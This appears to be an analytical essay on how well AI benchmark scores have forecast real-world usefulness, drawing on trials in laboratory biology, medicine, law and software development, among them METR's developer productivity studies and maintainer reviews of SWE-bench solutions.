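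Hong and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and leading language models (77 people). Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The researchers chose models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI based on their scores on relevant biology benchmarks.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus used to carry genes. Four participants with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

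The trial found no significant effect, but it was too small to rule out a large one. With only nine successes, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting success by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

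After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model to get a more precise estimate. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. If 20% of people would complete a task unaided, the estimate implies that 28% would complete it with a language model's help (interval about 15% to 52%). The estimate for a "typical" task treats the five tasks as random draws from all such tasks, although the researchers chose them.

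At 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the people with language models than of those without got that far. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (P = 0.059). A small benefit is therefore more likely than none, but the trial can't rule out that the models made no difference.

Tacit skill alone doesn't explain the pattern across tasks. The researchers had expected cell culture to be hard because it relies on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. But more than half of the participants managed it without a language model, and it was the task where the models seemed to help most. A major obstacle in assembling DNA was getting correct information. The models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended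 the wrong materials.

The trial measured how much a model helped people, which can differ greatly from what it could do by itself. The participants did the physical work, made the observations and decided when to trust an answer. A model might help someone who knows what to ask even if it could never run a laboratory. Similarly, being able to fold towels reliably might not make a robot any use as a teacher.

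Benchmark scores were a poor guide to how much the models helped. Leading models had outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without language models and 27% with them. Hong and colleagues suggest that the written tests mislead partly because experts write the questions, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because some techniques are easier to copy from a video than from a description.

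Participants who used the models more did not do better in cell culture. 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, and more practice with the models might have produced a larger benefit. Newer models might also help more, but everyone in the language-model group had access to much the same models, so the trial can't show whether a model with higher benchmark scores gives better help in a laboratory.

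## How well past benchmark scores forecast performance on new kinds of task

The specialists who overestimated how much language models would help novices in the laboratory were not unusual. People have made many forecasts from benchmark scores, and some of these can be checked against later measurements.

A forecast based on past benchmark scores can be wrong about how well a system will perform, how systems will rank, or how much of a job the tested tasks represent. Suppose a firm replaces its translators with a program that did well on a set of test sentences, then finds that nobody is left to ask clients what an ambiguous clause means. The program may translate as well as it did on the test, but the firm wrongly assumed that translators only translate sentences.

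### Photographs taken in people's homes

In 2015, a Microsoft team led by Kaiming He reported that its model missed 4.94% of ImageNet's test photographs when allowed five guesses for each, compared with an estimated 5.1% for a person. The team warned that the result did not mean machines were better than people at recognising objects in general, but some readers drew that conclusion.

Models lost 11% to 14% on Recht's new ImageNet pictures, and 40 to 45 percentage points on ObjectNet, a test that Andrei Barbu and colleagues published in 2019. ImageNet's pictures come from the web, where most chairs stand upright next to a table. For ObjectNet, Barbu's team paid people to photograph household objects at home, with random instructions about the angle, position and room, so a chair might lie on its side in a bathroom.

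Rankings held up much better. In 2020, Rohan Taori and colleagues compared about 200 models on several new sets of pictures, including ObjectNet. Among models trained only on ImageNet, a higher ImageNet score generally went with a higher score on the new pictures.

OpenAI's CLIP broke this pattern in 2021. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet instead of ImageNet's training set. CLIP and an older model, ResNet-101, both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, but CLIP scored 72.3% on ObjectNet and ResNet-101 scored 32.6%. ImageNet scores therefore predicted rankings well only while developers trained their models in much the same way.

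### A quiz champion in the cancer clinic

In February 2011, IBM's question-answering system Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Within days, IBM announced a medical partnership and said it expected the first commercial products in 18 to 24 months.

In the best-known case, MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Texas, spent about $62 million on a Watson-based adviser and shelved it before it reached routine use. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the university's auditors criticised how the centre had bought and paid for the system but said explicitly that they were not judging whether it worked.

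Results for another product, Watson for Oncology, were mixed. At a hospital in Bangalore, its recommendations agreed with those of a panel of doctors in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. But the news site STAT reported in 2018 that IBM's internal documents described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In 2022, IBM agreed to sell much of its health business.

IBM used Watson's success at one task, *Jeopardy!*, to forecast how it would perform across a large part of a profession. A *Jeopardy!* clue has one agreed answer, and IBM could train Watson on many thousands of old clues. Cancer specialists often disagree about treatment, and the oncology product learned largely from hypothetical patients created by doctors at one New York hospital. "Watson" had also become a brand name for several products, so the quiz result came from a different system than the one doctors used.

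### A bar exam and legal work

GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated American bar exam in March 2023. OpenAI said this was around the top 10% of test takers, and in the same sentence said that GPT-4 was less capable than people in many real-world situations. The forecasts that it would soon do lawyers' work came mostly from commentators, who seldom gave a date or a way to check them.

Even GPT-4's standing among human test takers depended on the comparison group, as Eric Martínez found in a 2024 reanalysis:

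| Comparison group | GPT-4's estimated percentile |
|---|---|
| February test takers in Illinois, many of whom had failed before | Near the 90th |
| July test takers in Illinois | Below the 69th |
| First-time test takers | About the 62nd |
| People who passed | About the 48th |

"Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance" estimates that GPT-4's essay score was at about the 15th percentile among people who passed the exam. The essays are closer to legal work than the multiple-choice questions are.

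Later studies measured performance on legal tasks directly. Jonathan Choi and colleagues gave 60 law students tasks such as drafting a contract, and randomly assigned whether they could use GPT-4. The students worked much faster with it, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently. Varun Magesh and colleagues found that commercial legal research tools that use language models gave false or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of questions.

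Newer models have done better. In a trial that Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues published in 2025, OpenAI's o1-preview made law students faster and improved the quality of their work on most tasks, though it also invented some sources. The bar exam result was a fair sign that models would be useful to lawyers, but a poor guide to how often GPT-4's legal research would be right. None of these studies measured how much of a lawyer's job a model could do.

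### Patients who ask a model for advice

Andrew Bean and his colleagues tested whether a language model's medical knowledge helps the people who use it. They randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use one of three language models or their usual method, such as a search engine. Each participant read a description of a medical problem, then had to name a condition that might explain it and decide what to do, such as call an ambulance or see a doctor.

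Given the full descriptions, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models did so in less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of cases, respectively. They were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and worse at naming a condition.

The models had the same knowledge as before, but participants often left out important details and didn't always pick the right suggestion from the models' answers. Bean and his colleagues found that neither the usual medical benchmarks nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures. Expecting the public to do nearly as well as the models meant assuming that the user's task was the same as the model's.

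The study used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024. Newer models may generate better questions, and the result may not apply to professionals. In a 2025 study of nearly 40,000 patient visits at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, clinicians with an AI tool that checked their decisions made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those without it. Clinicians know which symptoms to record, and the tool processed their notes automatically, so they didn't have to ask it a question.

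### Experienced developers with AI tools

Software is a harder test of benchmark forecasts because benchmarks cover it so heavily. In early 2025, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified by themselves. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR study, tested how much such models helped 16 programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one.

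The outcome was the relative change in working time:

change = average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed − 1.

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it. Economists predicted 61 minutes and machine-learning experts 62. The measured time was 119 minutes. Afterwards, the developers still believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

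The tasks differed from benchmark problems in ways that made AI less useful. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers already knew them well. Earlier trials had found large gains on simpler work, including one in which people with AI were 56% faster at writing a basic web server to satisfy tests they could see. The slowdown is consistent with the models' benchmark scores, since a model that solves half of a set of problems alone can still slow down an expert who has to check its work.

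METR (2026) repeated the trial from August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers:

| Trial | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later estimates probably understate the benefit of AI, because developers chose the tasks. Between 30% and 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others refused to take part, and one finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier.

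If AI saves 6% of the time on the tasks that developers submit, but 50% on the 30% of their work that they hold back, the overall saving is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 50, or about 19%, roughly three times the saving on submitted tasks. The 6% comes from an outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), which also estimates a 12% saving on submitted tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The 50% is hypothetical, because nobody has measured the saving on the tasks they held back.

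METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, so forecasts for 2026 based on the 2025 slowdown were probably wrong too. The size of the gain is still disputed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) notes that earlier randomised trials found developers 21% to 56% faster. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) cites field experiments with an average output gain of 26%. Becker and colleagues warn that such output measures can rise without more work getting done, for instance if developers split one change into several.

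Self-reported gains are larger. In a survey by METR (2026), people estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. Kwa (2026) concludes that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic, based on the company's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

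### Code that passes the tests but that maintainers would reject

Developers also have to get their changes accepted. METR (2026) asked four software maintainers to review AI-written solutions to 95 SWE-bench Verified problems as if deciding whether to merge them into the project. The solutions came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each solution.

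Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human solutions that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR used that figure to adjust the models' results:

adjusted acceptance = share of AI solutions accepted / 0.68.

A model with 34% of its solutions accepted therefore gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The models' solutions passed the automated tests in 265 of 475 attempts, or 56%. The adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points lower on average, or about 32%. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

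Here the problems stayed the same and only the standard of success changed. Some rejected solutions failed to fix the problem or broke other code, while others were just poorly written. The models got one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a rejected solution, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Better instructions might also have helped. But a 60% score did not mean that maintainers would accept 60% of a model's first attempts.

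The review is weaker evidence about trends and rankings. Acceptance rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when METR included only models that had been the best at their release. Models with nearly the same test score can create different amounts of work for a reviewer. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 problems and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

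Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that project developers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject another valid solution. METR looked for such errors on 27 problems and found them on only one. In METR's sample, at least, the tests overstated success much more than they understated it.

### Science questions and the economy

Tom Adamczewski's disappointment with GPQA concerns a much bigger inference, from benchmark scores to effects on the economy and society. On the Epoch AI podcast, he said that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer GPQA-style questions, he would have predicted far larger effects than those he saw when models reached about 50%. He partly blames his own naivety, but he also suspects a recurring problem in which designers try to capture something broad and models do well on the test without becoming as useful in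 practice.

Greg Burnham replied that benchmark progress had been a sign of something important, given how much companies and consumers now spend on AI. He thinks people were wrong about the form and speed of the effects. He defends Winograd schemas, puzzles about which person or thing a pronoun refers to, in a similar way. Some people once took success on them as a sign that general AI was near. General AI did not arrive when models solved them, but computers had become able to handle ordinary language. Adamczewski doubts that this alone would have changed much if progress had stopped there. Both accept that some tests are misleading, and Burnham counts Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov as a failed signal of general AI.

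Their disagreement is hard to settle because Adamczewski is reconstructing his forecast from memory, and the forecast has no figure for the economic effect. A published forecast by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has a similar problem. Responding to GDPval's results in September 2025, Clark (2025) wrote in *Import AI 429* that models would soon beat many people at the benchmark's tasks, and predicted, "Extremely strange things will happen to the economy!" He gave no date or measure, so nobody can say when the forecast has failed.

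Adamczewski thinks GDPval, which samples self-contained tasks from 44 occupations, has not so far been a successful leading indicator of automation. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on GDPval and similar tests to go along with greater usefulness, but say high scores would not imply the automation of whole professions.

### Coding agents and rankings that held

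Coding benchmarks also provide the clearest example of a successful forecast. When researchers introduced SWE-bench in 2023, the best model they tested solved about 2% of the problems. Scores then rose quickly, and useful coding agents followed. METR reports that by early 2026 Claude Code alone was writing about 4% of the changes on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. The developers who wouldn't work without AI for $50 an hour evidently valued it, although the first trial showed that developers can misjudge how much time it saves.

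A forecaster who took rising SWE-bench scores as a sign that coding agents would become useful was right, even though the scores overstated how many solutions maintainers would accept. But AI companies were training models on many kinds of programming at the time, so this is weak evidence about whether benchmark scores predict usefulness in work that nobody is training models to do.

Models have often kept their rankings on new tests. *GDP.xlsx* (2026) tested 20 model configurations on professional spreadsheet work. In both cases where it included two versions of the same model, the newer one did better, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 28 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Differences between the leading models are less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 30.3% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 29.1%, the reverse of their order on AA-Briefcase, but the gap is too small to count as a failed prediction. Argon,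 the best model, passed only 38.3% of its attempts.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tested rankings on a larger scale, with 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Its method predicts a model's missing scores from whatever scores the model already has. The predictions preserved 92.1% of the pairwise rankings of models on the same benchmark, allowing a five-point margin on the true scores. Like Epoch's capability formula, the method was tested on filling gaps in a table that already contained other models' results.

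The ranking of models can stay almost fixed while the level changes a lot. Zhu describes a price index for AI based on benchmark scores. Removing the benchmarks that might have leaked into training data barely changed the order of the models, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but it changed the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6.

### Predicting everyday reasoning and office work

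Most of these cases involve one model or one forecast. A study of *predictive validity* checks across many models whether those that do well on a benchmark also do well on some other task. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) did this for four tests of common sense, including WinoGrande. They gave 23 openly available models these tests and eight other tasks that also depend on unstated everyday knowledge, such as recognising sarcasm or working out what a speaker implies.

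Common-sense scores were often a poor guide to which model to choose for other tasks. A model's rank differed by an average of six places between a common-sense test and another task, compared with the 7.7 places expected if the rankings of the 23 models were unrelated. Some correlations between the common-sense tests and the task about what speakers imply were negative.

The two exceptions were a task that requires working out a person's false belief and one that requires following physical events in a short story. Gevers and Daelemans predicted each model family's accuracy from the other five families, first using only model size and three unrelated benchmarks. For the false-belief task, R² was −0.28, which is worse than guessing the average. Adding the common-sense scores raised it to 0.48. For the physical stories, R² rose from 0.04 to 0.45. The researchers suggest that these two tasks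 work more like the original tests, since both ask for the answer that fits a described situation.

Removing or rewording ambiguous questions did not make the benchmarks better overall at predicting performance on the other tasks. In one comparison, the original WinoGrande correlated at 0.88 with the false-belief task, while a reworded version correlated at only 0.35.

The results don't rule out better transfer in leading models, since the largest model tested had 72 billion parameters. Some tasks also had very few items. One had only 31, so a score of 50% on it has a standard error of 9 points, which would change many rankings even if the underlying abilities were closely related. The models also chose among fixed answers instead of writing their own.

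In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) had better results with tests designed for particular occupations. They had GPT-5-mini play a worker in each of 43 GDPval occupations and write requests the worker might send to a chatbot. An AI judge then compared ten models' answers with those of a reference model. These rankings had an average correlation of 0.67 with the rankings on GDPval tasks from the same occupation, so about three quarters of pairs of models kept their order.

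Wan and colleagues estimate that their requests cost less than $1,000 to produce, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval's tasks. In most comparisons, their tests matched GDPval at least as well as general benchmarks did. But with only ten models, a correlation of 0.67 in a single occupation has a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.9. The method also doesn't predict the GDPval scores themselves, because it measures whether a model beats a reference model, while GDPval measures whether it matches a professional.

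They also ranked the models separately on 20 randomly chosen work activities that are common in public chatbot records and on 20 from the remaining activities. The two sets of rankings correlated at 0.86 on average. This suggests that a ranking can carry over to work people seldom bring to chatbots, if that work can be described in a written request. But GPT-5-mini wrote all the requests used in the test, so they may be more alike than the work they represent.

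### Why the famous cases are a biased sample

People remember Watson and the bar exam because the outcomes were embarrassing or surprising. Writers rarely cover a model that topped one coding test and then did well on the next. Suppose 150 of 200 forecasts based on benchmark scores come true, and writers later discuss 40% of the failures but only 4% of the successes. Readers would hear of 20 failures and 6 successes and conclude that 77% of such forecasts fail, when the true figure is 25%. Companies that publicise only their successes would create the opposite bias.

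A fair tally of how often these forecasts fail would start with a list of forecasts recorded before anyone knew the results. Each would include the benchmark score, the model, the target task, the date and a numerical prediction that could turn out wrong. The people keeping the list would then follow up every forecast, including the uninteresting ones. METR's first developer trial and the laboratory trial with novices come closest to this because both collected expert forecasts in advance. The experts were too optimistic in both, but two trials are far too few to give a general failure rate.

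The tally would also need separate grades for forecasts of score levels, forecasts of rankings and inferences about whole jobs. The natural measure for levels is the average error in percentage points. For rankings, it is the share of pairs in the right order, where guessing gives 50%. Inferences about whole jobs would have to be checked against changes in working time, quality or employment, because a score on a second set of tasks would not test them.

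Past benchmark scores should be judged by how much they improve on a simpler forecast. In Zhu's data, release date and model size alone explained 46% of the variation in scores on the four economic benchmarks, while the average of the other benchmarks explained 77%. A forecaster could therefore have had some success without looking at any scores, just by predicting that newer models would do better.

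Even a complete list of past forecasts could count only those whose results somebody later measured. Forecasts about code or exam questions are much easier to check than forecasts about settling a dispute between two departments. The counted forecasts would therefore mostly concern the kinds of work that benchmarks already cover, and their success rate might not apply to other kinds.
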